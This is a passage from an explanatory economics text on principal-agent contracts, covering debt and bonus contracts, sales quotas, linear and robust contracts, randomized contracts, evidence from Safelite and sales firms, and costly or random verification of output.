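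Innes therefore requires that the investor's return not fall as output rises. The entrepreneur's pay can then rise by at most one unit for each extra unit of output. To keep the incentive as strong as possible at high outputs, the contract has to repay the investor out of low ones. The result is a debt contract, in which the investor receives all output up to a fixed amount, about 8.9 here, and the entrepreneur keeps the rest. For the entrepreneur, this is a call option, which pays nothing until output exceeds the debt and then rises one for one.

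The principal's original contract, 15 for an output of 80, already meets this requirement. The principal keeps 0, 40 or 65, as if the agent owed a debt of 65. A fixed bonus and a debt give the same payments here because only one possible output passes the threshold. They would differ if outputs of 70 and 90 were also possible.

Even with a risk-neutral agent, whether debt is the best contract depends on how effort and luck combine to produce output. In *The Form of Incentive Contracts*, Poblete and Spulber (2011) consider raising the agent's pay by one unit at some output and at every higher one. The cost of the raise depends on the chance that luck is good enough to reach that output. The incentive it adds depends on the chance that luck leaves the agent right at that output, and on how easily effort can substitute for luck there. They call the incentive divided by the cost the critical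 ratio. If the ratio rises with luck, debt is optimal. If it falls, the best contract is a capped bonus, under which the agent keeps each extra unit of output up to a limit and gains nothing beyond it. If it is constant, a linear payment does as well as any other contract.

The monotone likelihood ratio property implies a rising critical ratio, but the ratio can also rise without that property, so the case for debt is broader than Innes's assumptions suggest. Poblete and Spulber also cite work by Ian Jewitt, Ohad Kadan and Jeroen Swinkels showing that limits on payments can lead to similar, option-like contracts for risk-averse agents, without requiring the principal's return to rise with output.

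Upper and lower limits on pay also affect which further evidence is worth having. Chaigneau and colleagues show that, under a live-or-die contract, an additional signal is useful only if it is informative about effort when output is right at the bar, because pay is already at one of its limits everywhere else. A principal might therefore sensibly investigate borderline results and ignore the causes of very bad or very good ones, even if the agent sometimes profits from luck.

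### Sales quotas

Requiring that pay never fall as output rises can also lead to a fixed bonus. *A Theory of Sales Quotas with Limited Liability and Rent Sharing* (Oyer, 2000) shows that, under certain assumptions, the best pay plan for a salesperson is a single bonus for meeting a quota. *Optimal Monitoring Design* (Georgiadis and Szentes, 2020) summarises the model as one in which the agent is risk-neutral, pay cannot fall as output rises, and the evidence of effort is strongest at an intermediate level of sales.

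Exceptional sales might be weaker evidence of effort than good ones. Suppose the running example is a sales job with one more possible result: a giant customer calls, and sales reach 160. This happens with probability 0.05 whether or not the agent works. Sales of 80 now have probability 0.65 with effort and 0.1 without it, a difference of 0.55, so the reward must be 9/0.55 = 16.4. Ideally, the principal would pay this for sales of 80 and nothing for 160, at an average cost of 10.6. But an agent who landed the giant customer would then earn more by hiding half the order.

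If pay cannot fall as sales rise, the principal must also pay at least 16.4 for sales of 160, which raises the average cost to 11.5. Paying more than that for 160 would add cost without adding incentive, so the salesperson gets a fixed bonus for reaching 80 and nothing extra for exceeding it. More generally, the best quota is the one for which the results at or above it, taken together, are the strongest evidence of effort.

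Oyer finds similar results when the salesperson is somewhat risk-averse. The theory seems to fit jobs in which a few lucky deals dominate the top of the range. If the largest sales are also the strongest evidence of effort, it would be better to raise the quota until some cap on the bonus gets in the way. (Georgiadis and Szentes derive single bonuses from the cost of checking instead, an explanation that belongs with the question of when to check.)

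### Rare and severe penalties

In the 1970s Mirrlees found a scheme that comes arbitrarily close to the first best even when the agent is risk-averse. The principal pays a flat wage unless output is extremely low, in which case the agent faces a very severe penalty. The scheme works because output that low can be almost conclusive evidence of shirking.

Suppose again that output is normally distributed and effort raises its average by one standard deviation. If the bar is two standard deviations below a shirking agent's average, it is three below a working agent's. The probability of falling below the bar is then 2.3% for a shirking agent and 0.13% for a working agent. To deter shirking, the penalty, measured in utility, must be about 47 times the cost of effort. A working agent then expects to lose 6% of the cost of effort to penalties, which the principal has to make up in the flat wage.

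If the bar is one standard deviation lower, the penalty has to be about 760 times the cost of effort, but an agent who works incurs it only once in about 30,000 jobs, so the expected loss drops to 2.4% of the cost of effort. As the bar is lowered further, the expected loss approaches zero, and the flat wage approaches what the principal would pay if effort were contractible.

The scheme needs penalties of unlimited size, so it can't be used with an agent who has limited liability, or with the risk-averse agent of the previous section, whose utility is the square root of pay. The flat wage gives that agent about 5.5 units of utility, so cutting pay to zero takes away only that much. Effort reduces the agent's utility by 3 units, so even the milder of the two penalties above would have to be 140 units. The scheme can work with logarithmic utility, because it falls without limit as pay approaches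 zero.

The evidence that an agent did not work also has to grow stronger without limit as results get worse. In the running example, the worst result is only seven times as likely without effort as with it, and a working agent gets it one time in ten. The normal distribution has this property, but a small departure from it can ruin the scheme. Suppose one job in a thousand collapses for reasons unrelated to effort. With the lower bar, a working agent's expected loss rises from 2.4% of the cost of effort to 78%, because most of the agents who fall below the bar are now just unlucky. Occasional false fails by the check would have the same effect.

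It's hard to see how a principal could rule this out, because nobody learns from experience how likely a one-in-30,000 event is, or how effort changes the odds. The penalty must also be credible, but if the scheme succeeds, every agent works, and the principal has to ruin people it knows are innocent. Mirrlees's result therefore seems most useful as a warning about the model. If penalties are unlimited and everyone is assumed to know the extreme odds, the principal loses almost nothing by being unable to observe effort.

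A rare and very large bonus can achieve the same thing if the agent is not too risk-averse. Georgiadis and Szentes prove this for a principal who can buy evidence about effort. Their example is an agent whose constant relative risk aversion, which measures how fast an extra unit of money loses its value as pay rises, is below one half. Square-root utility has a value of exactly one half, so it does not meet the condition.

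### Effort and risk around the bar

In the models so far, the agent chooses effort once, before any luck is settled. On a longer job, the agent can often see how the work is going, and a threshold payment then motivates some agents far more than others. Suppose the agent can make one more push late in the job, at a cost of 3. With a bonus of 15, the push is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of passing by at least 0.2. An agent who already has a 90% chance of passing can raise it by at most 0.1. An agent who is far behind may also be unable to raise it by 0.2, even if the push would greatly improve the output.

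A threshold payment also rewards gambling by an agent who is about to miss the bar. Suppose the job is certain to be worth 40, but the agent can switch to a risky method that yields 80 one time in three and 0 otherwise. Switching lowers the expected value of the output from 40 to 26.7 but raises the agent's expected pay from 0 to 5. An agent who is sure of reaching 80 would instead refuse a risk that might double the output if it might also ruin it. Debt creates a similar temptation, as Poblete and Spulber note, because the lender bears much of the loss when a risky project fails.

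When the principal pays bonuses period by period, the agent can also shift output from one period to another, which creates no value for the principal. A salesperson just short of this year's quota can offer a customer a discount to sign in December instead of January. One who has already met the quota, or has no hope of meeting it, may save the order for next year.

### Evidence from sales and schools

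Firms' sales follow the pay calendar. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal year ends and nonlinear incentive contracts*, studied US firms between 1985 and 1992. Because firms end their fiscal years in different months, he could separate the effect of the fiscal year from that of the seasons. Manufacturers' sales were higher at the end of the fiscal year than in the middle, and lower at the beginning. Steenburgh (2008) describes the pattern as a rise in reported revenue in the fourth quarter and a dip in the first, and considers it consistent with salespeople or executives responding to their contracts.

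Revenue figures alone can't show how much of the rise comes from harder work and how much from moving orders. The dip in the first quarter suggests at least some orders moved, but people might also be resting after a final push.

*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) examined individual deals at a leading seller of business software. The data covered nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, with an average price of about $350,000 and an average discount of over 30% (Kwak, 2014, *The Cost of Comp Plans*). The firm paid a commission whose rate rose with the salesperson's total for the period, rather than setting a single bar. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2019), a blog post about the research, gives typical rates of 5% for sales of $500,000, 8% for $1 million and up to 25% for $8 million.

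If the rate applies to the whole total, a salesperson who sells $500,000 in each of two quarters earns $50,000 altogether, while one who sells $1 million in one quarter earns $80,000. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much the salesperson would have gained or lost by closing it a quarter earlier or later, and estimated the extra discount given to close it when the commission was highest. Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal paid them more. The mispricing cost the firm 6–8% of its revenue.

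A reader with 25 years in the industry disputed Kwak's account, arguing that managers' pressure is the main cause of quarter-end discounts, which managers usually have to approve. Such pressure may well explain some of the discounting, but Larkin's estimate relies on differences in what each salesperson stood to gain, which pressure on the whole sales force would not obviously produce.

Managers also have quotas of their own. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used data from 244 firms to study sales managers who were close to theirs. Such a manager benefits from keeping weak salespeople and lowering their quotas. Benson estimates that this motive explains 13–15% of the decisions to retain poor performers or adjust their quotas.

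These findings don't prove that the firms would do better with another plan, because Larkin's 6–8% covers the cost of the gaming but not the benefit of the effort that the plan produces. Kwak points out that accelerating commissions may induce enough extra work to offset the lost revenue.

*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) reports a randomised experiment that measured the effect of a nonlinear pay schedule on the work of teachers at schools run by the charity Seva Mandir in rural India. The researchers randomly assigned 57 of 113 schools to a programme in which the teacher had a photograph taken with the students at the start and end of each day, using a camera with tamperproof date and time stamps. The photographs verified attendance, so in this report's terms they were an inspection of effort, not a check of output.

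J-PAL's *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural Udaipur, India* reports that teachers in the other schools earned the usual 1,000 rupees a month, about $22. Teachers with cameras were guaranteed 500 rupees and earned another 50 for each valid day above a monthly minimum. This is a threshold followed by a linear payment, so a teacher who could no longer reach the minimum had nothing more to earn that month.

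Unannounced visits found 42% of teachers absent in the comparison schools and 21% in the camera schools, where test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues used a model of the teachers' daily choices to separate the effect of the money from any effect of feeling watched. They could do this because the cameras were there every day, whereas the money at stake on a given day depended on how many days the teacher had already worked. They found that the financial incentive alone could explain the whole difference in attendance.

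The teachers also taught when they turned up. *Monitoring Works* (Duflo and Hanna, 2005), an earlier report on the experiment, found that when their schools were open, teachers in the camera schools were as likely to be teaching as those in the other schools. A year after the programme began, children in the camera schools were 40% more likely to gain admission to regular schools.

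## Linear payments: a share of checked output

In the running example, effort raises the average value of output by 48 and costs the agent 9, so the smallest share that gets the agent to work is 9/48, or 18.75%. The principal then pays a working agent 12 on average, compared with 10.5 under the best threshold payment. The share costs more because it also pays 7.5 for an output of 40, which is no evidence of effort.

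Yet shares are common. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) describes linear contracts, such as sales commissions, as the most widespread form in practice. Piece rates, which pay a fixed sum per unit produced, are also linear, although Helper, Kleiner and Wang note that their use in manufacturing has declined in recent decades. If shares cost more than bonuses, they must have a benefit that the model so far leaves out. They may keep incentives steady as the agent sees how the job is going. They may also protect a principal who does not know everything the agent could do.

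### Steady incentives over a long job

With a share of, say, 37.5%, a late push that costs the agent 3 is worthwhile whenever it adds at least 8 to average output, regardless of how much the agent has already produced. Under a threshold payment, a late push was not worthwhile for agents far above or far below the bar. Gambles that reduce average output also lose their appeal under a linear payment, because they reduce the agent's average pay. A salesperson on a constant commission gains nothing by moving an order from January to December.

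*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1987) gives conditions under which a linear payment is optimal. The agent works over time, sees output accumulate and can adjust effort at every moment. Output follows a Brownian motion, a continuous random path, and effort determines its average rate of growth. The principal could make pay depend on the whole path, but the best contract is a linear function of the final total.

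The agent has constant absolute risk aversion, so getting richer does not change their attitude to a given gamble. Their utility from an amount of money m is −e^(−rm), where r measures risk aversion. The cost of effort is in money or something equivalent. The agent therefore views the second half the same way whether the first half went well or badly. The principal wants the same effort at every moment and has to offer the same incentive to get it.

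The other step is to look at a very short interval, over which a Brownian motion behaves like a coin toss that moves output up or down by a tiny amount. With only two possible results, any payment schedule is a straight line. Since the slope is the same at every moment, the payments add up to a fixed sum plus a share of total output.

The size of the share comes from a simpler problem with the same answer. Let the agent choose effort a at a cost of ka²/2, and let output be a plus normally distributed noise with variance σ². Pay is β + αx, where x is output, α is the share and β is a base wage. For an agent with constant absolute risk aversion, a normally distributed payment is worth its average minus r/2 times its variance. The contract is therefore worth

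β + αa − ka²/2 − rα²σ²/2

to the agent, who maximises this by choosing a = α/k. The base wage only divides the gains between the two parties, so the principal picks the share that maximises their total:

α/k − α²/(2k) − rα²σ²/2

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α = 1/(1 + rkσ²)

The share is smaller if the agent is more risk-averse, if output is noisier, or if the cost of additional effort rises faster. For example, suppose k = 0.01, r = 0.04, and the standard deviation of the noise is 50. Then rkσ² = 1 and the agent gets half of the output. Effort is 50 instead of the efficient 100, and the total gain is 25 instead of 50. If the standard deviation falls to 25, the share rises to 80% and the gain to 40. With no noise or no risk aversion, the share is 100% and the agent in effect buys the project, as in the first section.

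The formula is easy to work with, and economists have used it widely, including for jobs with several tasks (covered in the section on effort aimed at the check). But a linear contract is not the best one for the one-shot problem just solved. Exponential utility falls without limit as pay falls, so Mirrlees's rare, severe penalties would come arbitrarily close to the first best. Long jobs undermine these penalties, because an agent who can watch the running total would slack while it was safely above the threshold and work only when it came close.

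### Which assumption does the work

Holmström and Milgrom attribute their linear result partly to the agent's freedom to choose among many strategies, which lets the agent exploit a complicated payment schedule. Carroll (2015) disagrees in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*. He attributes the result to the problem's unchanging structure, because under constant absolute risk aversion the best incentives from now on do not depend on what has happened so far.

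The result depends on restrictive assumptions, which supports Carroll's argument. Edmans and Gabaix (2009), in *Tractability in Incentive Contracting*, point out that it requires exponential utility, effort that costs money, normally distributed noise and continuous time. Otherwise, past success can change the agent's willingness to bear risk and can make an extra unit of pay less valuable relative to the burden of effort. Both effects apply to the agent with square-root utility in the second section, who would need steeper incentives after a run of good results.

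Whether the agent works in continuous time or in separate rounds also affects whether a linear contract is best. When an agent with constant absolute risk aversion repeats a job in separate rounds, the best contract is linear in the number of times each result occurs, but not necessarily in total output. The principal may pay more for two outputs of 40 than for an 80 and a 0. Edmans and Gabaix also cite work showing that the linear contract is not optimal if the agent can adjust effort only at fixed dates, however many there are. In other work they cite, the linear contract is optimal even with separate rounds if the agent can secretly destroy profits and the principal sees only the final total.

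Their own solution is to let the agent see each period's luck before, rather than after, choosing that period's effort. The incentive then has to be right for every possible realization of luck, not just on average, which leaves the principal much less choice of contract. If effort costs money, the cheapest contract for a given level of effort is again linear, whatever the agent's risk aversion or the distribution of luck.

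Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise*, ask whether a principal who only wants profit would choose such steady incentives. Their agent is risk-neutral, cannot be paid less than zero and sees the luck before choosing effort. The principal knows the average luck and the worst possible luck, but not the distribution, and judges each contract by its lowest possible expected profit. If good luck has no upper limit, the best contract gets the same effort every time, but it does not pay a share of all output.

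Suppose output is the amount the agent adds, x, plus luck, which is never negative. Adding x costs the agent x²/200, and the principal wants the agent to add 50. Paying half of all output achieves this, but even with the worst luck the agent receives 25 for effort that costs 12.5. If the principal instead pays nothing on the first 25 of output and half of everything above that, the agent still adds 50 and the principal saves 12.5. So the case for steady incentives supports paying a constant share of each additional unit over the range of outputs that actually occur, but not necessarily paying that share from the first unit.

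### When the principal does not know every option

Holmström and Milgrom suspected that linear contracts are popular because they are robust, and that a model in which the principal assigns a probability to everything could not properly show this. In Carroll's model, the principal knows some of the agent's options, including the cost and distribution of output of each, but assigns no probabilities to what other options the agent may have. The principal judges a contract by its lowest expected profit across all possible sets of additional options. Both parties are risk-neutral, and pay cannot be negative.

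A share provides a guarantee in three steps. Suppose the agent gets a fraction α of output.

1. The agent can always choose one of the known options. If the best of them leaves the agent with V after the cost of effort, any option the agent prefers must leave them with at least V.
2. No option has a negative cost, so average pay must also be at least V.
3. The principal keeps (1 − α)/α for every unit the agent receives, so the principal gets at least

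(1 − α)/α × V

In the running example, a share of 37.5% gives a working agent 24 − 9 = 15. The principal keeps 62.5%, or 5/3 of whatever the agent is paid, so it is guaranteed an average of at least 25. This argument assumes only that the unknown options don't have a negative cost to the agent.

To find the best share when one known option matters, let that option have average output E and cost c. Then V = αE − c, and the guarantee becomes

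(1 − α)(E − c/α) = E + c − αE − c/α

Setting the derivative to zero gives α = √(c/E), and the guarantee is (√E − √c)². For the option of working, the guarantee is (8 − 3)² = 25, with a share of √(9/64), or 37.5%. The known option of doing nothing produces an average output of 16 at no cost, so its guarantee is only 16, and the principal should aim for effort.

The threshold payment of 15 for an output of 80 does much worse. It leaves an agent who works with 1.5 on average. Suppose the agent can also take a gamble that requires no effort and yields 80 slightly more than one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The gamble gives the agent slightly more than 1.5 on average, so the agent takes it instead of working. Average output falls from 64 to about 8, and the principal keeps about 6.5 instead of 53.5.

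| Contract | Principal keeps, if there are no unknown options | Principal's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 16 | 16 |
| 15 for an output of 80 | 53.5 | 6.5 |
| 32 for an output of 80 | 41.6 | 20.1 |
| Share of 18.75% | 52 | 13 |
| Share of 37.5% | 40 | 25 |

A bonus of about 32 gives the highest guarantee of any bonus for an output of 80, but the 37.5% share gives a higher guarantee still. The first row makes the usual assumption that an indifferent agent does what the principal wants.

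A principal who finds planning for the worst case too pessimistic may still prefer a share. Suppose the principal worries only about the free gamble. Under the 18.75% share, the agent would get about 1.5 from gambling and 3 from working, so the agent works and the principal keeps 52. Choosing this share over the bonus costs the principal 1.5 if the gamble does not exist and saves about 45 if it does, so the share is better if the principal puts the chance of the gamble existing above about 3%. The larger share of 37.5% is harder to justify this way, because it costs another 12 to protect against options that may be quite unlikely.

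### Why no other contract guarantees more

Carroll proves that no single contract, however complicated, has a better guarantee than the best share. His proof converts any contract, such as the bonus of 15, into a linear one whose guarantee is at least as good.

On a plot of pay against output, the bonus gives three points: pay of 0 at outputs of 0 and 40, and pay of 15 at an output of 80. An unknown option can mix these results in any proportions, so its average output and average pay can fall anywhere in the triangle between the points. The agent will accept only combinations with average pay of at least 1.5. The worst of these for the principal is on the triangle's upper edge, the line from an output of 0 to an output of 80, because each level of average pay comes with the least output there.

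Used as a contract, that line pays the agent 15/80 of output, or 18.75%, the smallest share that induces effort. It pays the same as the bonus when output is 0 or 80, and 7.5 more when output is 40. Under both contracts, the principal is sure of at least 65/15 times what the agent gets, since the principal keeps 65 and the agent 15 when output is 80. But the extra payment at 40 raises what a working agent is left with from 1.5 to 3, so the principal's guarantee rises from 6.5 to 13. For other contracts, the line may include a fixed payment, which the principal can drop without affecting the agent's choice.

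The argument depends on limited liability. Without it, the principal could be sure of 55 by selling the project to the agent at that price, since additional options can only make the agent more willing to buy. The argument also fails if the agent can gain a lot from bad behaviour itself. Carroll says the model does not suit cases where the agent might steal all the output.

Allowing for just one unknown option leads to the same contract, provided the possibilities for that option include enough kinds of gamble. A share remains optimal even if output is never free, as long as the principal knows the minimum cost of producing each average level of output. But if the minimum cost also depends on how variable the output is, the best contract may include a term in the square of output.

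Economists often assume that the principal knows all the agent's options, and then allow only linear contracts to keep the mathematics simple. Carroll warns that his result doesn't justify this. The share that is best when the principal knows every option generally differs from the share with the best guarantee. Here they are 18.75% and 37.5%, respectively.

### Choosing the share by lottery

*Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) proves that a principal can improve on Carroll's guarantee by choosing the contract at random, whenever the best single contract is a share above zero. The agent sees which contract was drawn before deciding what to do.

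Suppose the principal tosses a coin between shares of 37.5% and 27.5%. Under the 37.5% share, the worst unknown option for the principal takes no effort and has an average output of about 40. Under the 27.5% share, the worst option also takes no effort and has an average output of about 31. If both are available, the agent produces about 40 under either share, because the option with the higher output takes no more effort. Half the time, the principal pays the smaller share for that output. The coin toss therefore guarantees the principal 27, compared with 25 for the best single share. If there are no unknown options, it yields 43.2 instead of 40.

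The case for linear contracts holds even when the principal chooses a contract by lottery. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that, given any lottery over finitely many contracts, the principal can replace each contract with a linear one, keep the probabilities the same, and have at least as good a guarantee.

This is hard to prove because an option designed to spoil one contract is also available to the agent under every other contract. Kambhampati and colleagues show that these links between contracts need not form a circle. The principal can start with a contract whose replacement doesn't depend on the others, then replace the rest with linear ones one at a time.

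They also find the best lottery. If U(α) is what the agent gets from the best known option under a share of α, the guarantee is the highest value of

U(α)/(−ln(1 − α))

The principal draws the share from a continuous range between zero and the α that achieves this maximum. In the running example, the top of the range is about 48.1% and the guarantee is about 33.2.

If there are no unknown options, the lottery yields the same 33.2, while a fixed share of 37.5% would yield 40. The lottery does worse because about a third of the time the draw is below 18.75%, which is too low to get effort from an agent who has only the known options. The coin toss seems the better of the two lotteries unless the principal is very worried about the worst case.

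Randomizing also helps only if the unknown options do not depend on the draw. Kambhampati notes that if the principal imagines the worst option being settled after the contract is known, the lottery is worth no more than its individual contracts. When the options come from physical facts, such as the available technology, a draw made just before the offer seems unlikely to change them. A principal has more reason to doubt the lottery if she fears that the agent will look for ways to exploit the particular contract on offer.

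### How much a share can cost

A principal who does know every option might still want a share because it is simple. Dütting and colleagues show that if the agent has n possible actions, the best contract can earn the principal up to n times as much as the best share. This limit holds even when the best share is compared with the first best.

To see why, list the actions that some share can induce, in order of average output. Let R be the average output of an action and c its cost. The agent switches from action i − 1 to action i when the share reaches

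αᵢ = (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁)/(Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁)

At that share the agent is indifferent between the two actions, so the principal gets the whole increase in surplus from the switch. The principal's total profit from action i, (1 − αᵢ)Rᵢ, is at least this increase. The efficient surplus is the sum of all the increases, so it can't exceed the sum of the profits at each of these shares. With n actions, that sum is at most n times the profit from the best share.

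An extreme case comes close to this limit. Suppose an agent can produce exactly 1, 100 or 10,000, at costs of 0, 98.01 and 9,997.02. The principal can pay 9,997.02 for an output of 10,000 and nothing otherwise, and keep 2.98. To get the same output with a share, the principal has to pay 99.99% and keeps 1, the same as from paying nothing and accepting an output of 1. A share does badly here because each step costs nearly as much as it adds, and the principal pays the share on all of the output when only the last step needs to be rewarded.

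The loss can be this large only if the actions also differ enormously in both output and cost. Dütting and colleagues show that the limit on the loss grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest average output, and likewise for costs. Limiting the number of possible results does not help, since even with three of them the loss can be arbitrarily large if there are enough actions. In the running example, the best contract earns 53.5 and the best share 52, a difference of less than 3%. (Linear pay also gains less from richer data, as the section on errors in the check explains.)

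Dütting and colleagues give another reason to pay a share of output. If the principal knows every action, its cost and its average output, but not how likely each result is, a linear contract has the best worst-case payoff, because average pay under it depends only on average output.

If the principal in the running example knows that output averages 64 with effort and 16 without, but not the probabilities in the table, a share of 18.75% still gets effort and earns 52. The bonus of 15 may fail. With the same averages, a working agent might produce 80 only 60% of the time and 40 otherwise, while an idle agent might produce 80 as often as 20% of the time. Effort would then raise expected pay by only 6, too little to make the agent work. To be sure of getting effort, the principal would have to raise the bonus to 22.5. If a working agent in fact produces 80 in 80% of cases, this bonus costs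 18 on average and leaves the principal with 46.

This kind of ignorance seems more common than the kind in Carroll's model. A firm may well know its salespeople's average sales, with and without effort, long before it knows the probability of each level of sales.

### Piece rates at Safelite

The best-known evidence on linear pay comes from the Safelite Glass Corporation, the largest installer of car windows in the United States. During 1994 and 1995 the company gradually moved its installers from hourly wages to a piece rate averaging about $20 per window. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (2000) found that output per worker rose by 44% and profits also rose.

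An earlier version of the study, Lazear (1996), explains where the gain came from. The data covered 3,707 installers over 19 months, most of whom worked under both systems. The same worker's output rose by about 20% after the change. The rest came from changes in who worked there. The piece rate made the job more attractive to fast installers, and the most productive workers became less likely to leave relative to the others. A given worker's pay rose by a little under 10%, so workers received about half of the increase in their own productivity.

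Safelite did not assign the piece rate at random, and new managers had arrived before the change. Lazear controlled for differences between months and years, and because Safelite introduced the piece rate gradually, he could compare workers on the two systems in the same month. The gain grew with time on the piece rate, whereas a gain from novelty would have faded. Some of that growth may have come from weaker workers leaving.

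A piece rate based only on the number of windows installed would have rewarded careless work. Most faults at Safelite showed up quickly, as broken windshields, and the company knew who had installed each one. The installer had to replace the windshield without pay, and buy the new glass from the company, before taking on more paid work. Safelite also used a system in which a randomly chosen worker in the same shop did the repair without pay. The other workers knew whose mistake it was, and pressed anyone who caused too many repairs to improve or resign.

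These rules made the piece rate closer to a payment for checked output. They also took money from the installer after a failure, which the basic model with limited liability rules out. Checking took little work because customers found the faults themselves. Such a scheme would be much harder to run if defects appeared years later or had many possible causes.

The study compares a piece rate with an hourly wage, so it does not show that a linear payment is better than a bonus for reaching a target. Safelite's plan was also not strictly linear, because it guaranteed installers about $11 an hour, and many earned no more than that in some weeks. Installers whose piece-rate earnings were below the guarantee got no extra pay for one more window, although they might have risked dismissal if they stayed there for long.

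Paying by the piece also requires counting the pieces. Safelite already recorded every installation in a computer system it had bought mainly to control inventory and reduce delays. Lazear suggests that firms that pay by the hour may be the ones for which measuring output would cost more than it gained.

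## Deciding when to check: costly and random verification

So far, checking has been free. Suppose instead that the principal must spend k to prove what a job is worth, and has no other usable evidence of its quality. In the running example, a principal who checks every job pays the agent 10.5 on average and spends another k on checking. Effort adds 48 to the value of the output, so inducing effort this way is worthwhile only if k is at most 37.5.

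Leaving some jobs unchecked saves money, provided the agent cannot be sure that any particular job will go unchecked. We assume here that the principal can announce a checking policy and commit to it; the section on who checks covers principals who cannot. With commitment, the principal is never worse off waiting for early evidence before deciding whether to check further because, as Strausz (2005) points out in *Timing of Verification Procedures*, the principal could always commit to ignoring that evidence.

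### Checking only after default

One of the earliest theories of costly checks concerns hidden income rather than hidden effort. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) describes two people, one of whom has an uncertain income, such as the return on a project. Only the project's owner sees the income unless the two pay for a check, which is always accurate. They agree in advance which incomes call for a check and how much the owner hands over in each case.

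Because the owner can lie about income, only some contracts are workable. The payment must be the same for all unchecked incomes, since otherwise the owner would always report the one with the smallest payment. For a checked income, the payment plus the cost of the check must be less than that fixed sum, or the owner would not ask for a check.

Townsend proves, under certain assumptions about costs and attitudes to risk, that the best contract requires checking every income below some cutoff and none above it. The owner is risk-averse and values relief from the fixed payment most when income is low. The contract resembles ordinary debt, in which a firm either pays its lender a fixed sum or defaults and is audited. It also resembles insurance with a deductible, in which the policyholder claims only for large losses and the insurer verifies the claims.

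Suppose a borrower's project yields 0, 40 or 80 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the lender must receive 27 on average before the cost of checks. A debt of 30 achieves this, because the borrower can repay it nine times in ten. The lender checks only when the borrower claims to have nothing, which happens one time in ten. A share of about 42% of the output would also bring in 27 on average, but the borrower would then owe less after an output of 40 than after 80. The lender would therefore have to check every report below 80, or three reports in ten.

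The lender recovers no money by checking a borrower who really has nothing, but checks anyway to stop borrowers with 40 or 80 from making the same claim.

Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, likewise find that standard debt is optimal in a simple model of borrowing and lending. Investment in the model is lower than in the first best if costly bankruptcy is possible.

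Debt also appeared in Innes's model of the entrepreneur, where both parties could contract on output, but there it was attractive because it gave the entrepreneur a strong incentive to work. In Townsend's model, output is pure luck, and debt is attractive because it needs few checks. A check in his model also reveals everything there is to know. When effort is hidden, even a perfect check of output doesn't show whether the agent worked, so a principal may want to follow it with a second check.

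Under Townsend's contract, the lender checks every default, which is more than is needed to keep borrowers honest. Suppose the lender instead checks with probability π when a borrower claims to have nothing, and takes everything from a borrower caught lying. A risk-neutral borrower with 40 keeps 10 by repaying the debt and 40(1 − π) on average by lying. A probability of 0.75 is therefore enough to remove the gain from lying, and a borrower with 80 has even less reason to lie. The lender now checks 7.5% of projects instead of 10%.

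Townsend shows something similar and calls it "a major criticism of the deterministic scheme". If the penalty for lying can be severe enough, the lender can check as rarely as it likes.

### A second look after a bad result

In *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies*, Dye (1986) applies costly checking to hidden effort. The principal sees output for free and can then pay for more information about what the agent did. Dye shows that in a variety of settings the best policy is "lower-tailed", meaning that the principal investigates if and only if output falls below a critical level.

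The risk-averse agent from the second section, whose utility is the square root of pay, shows why. When the principal sees output for free and has no other evidence, average pay is 32.44. Now add the second test from that section, which comes out well with probability 0.9 if the agent worked and 0.5 if not. Suppose the principal can use it after only one of the three outputs:

| Output that triggers the second test | How often a working agent triggers it | Saving in average pay | Most the principal would spend per test |
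|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.81 | 8.1 |
| 40 | 20% | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| 80 | 70% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Without the test, an agent with an output of 0 receives only 1.27, and an agent who works still produces 0 one time in ten. Nine in ten of these unlucky workers pass the test. The principal can then pay 5.90 after an output of 0 if the agent passes and nothing if the agent fails. After an output of 80, there is little doubt that the agent worked, because a shirking agent seldom produces that much.

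*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions that Dye's result needs. Higher output and a better result from the second look must each be stronger evidence of effort (the monotone likelihood ratio property). Given the agent's effort, the result of the second look must be independent of output. The agent must be strictly risk-averse, payments must have limits, and the cost of looking must vary with output in a regular way.

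Kim and Suh (1992), in *Conditional Monitoring Policy Under Moral Hazard*, let the principal choose how much to spend on the second check, not only whether to run it. If extra spending brings diminishing returns, the principal spends less when output is higher, again in a variety of settings. The agent's exact attitude to risk can also matter. *Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis* shows that how two auditing policies compare may depend on where they place the agent's risk, as well as on how much risk they create.

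The example above depends on the agent being risk-averse. With the risk-neutral agent, as the second section showed, the test is useful only after an output of 80, so the principal should check only successes and would spend up to about 1 on each check.

### Checking at random

Now suppose again that the principal has no free evidence, and must pay k to check output. It can choose the jobs to check by lottery. If it checks half of them, a pass has to be worth 30 to the risk-neutral agent instead of 15, because the result now counts only half the time. Two contracts offer this:

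- The principal pays 30 only after a checked pass. A working agent collects with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so average pay is 10.5, the same as when the principal checks every job.
- The principal pays 30 unless a check fails. A working agent collects with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85, so average pay is 25.5.

Under both contracts, an agent who works expects to be paid 9 more than one who shirks, before subtracting the cost of effort. But the second contract also pays for every unchecked job, whether or not the agent worked. A shirking agent expects 16.5 under it, so the working agent's rent is also 16.5, compared with 1.5 under the first contract.

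More generally, if the principal checks a fraction q of jobs, the payment has to be 15/q. Under the second contract, a working agent misses it with probability 0.3q, so pay and checking together cost

(15/q)(1 − 0.3q) + kq = 15/q − 4.5 + kq

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the best rate:

q = √(15/k)

This applies if k is above 15. If checks are cheaper than that, the principal should check every job.

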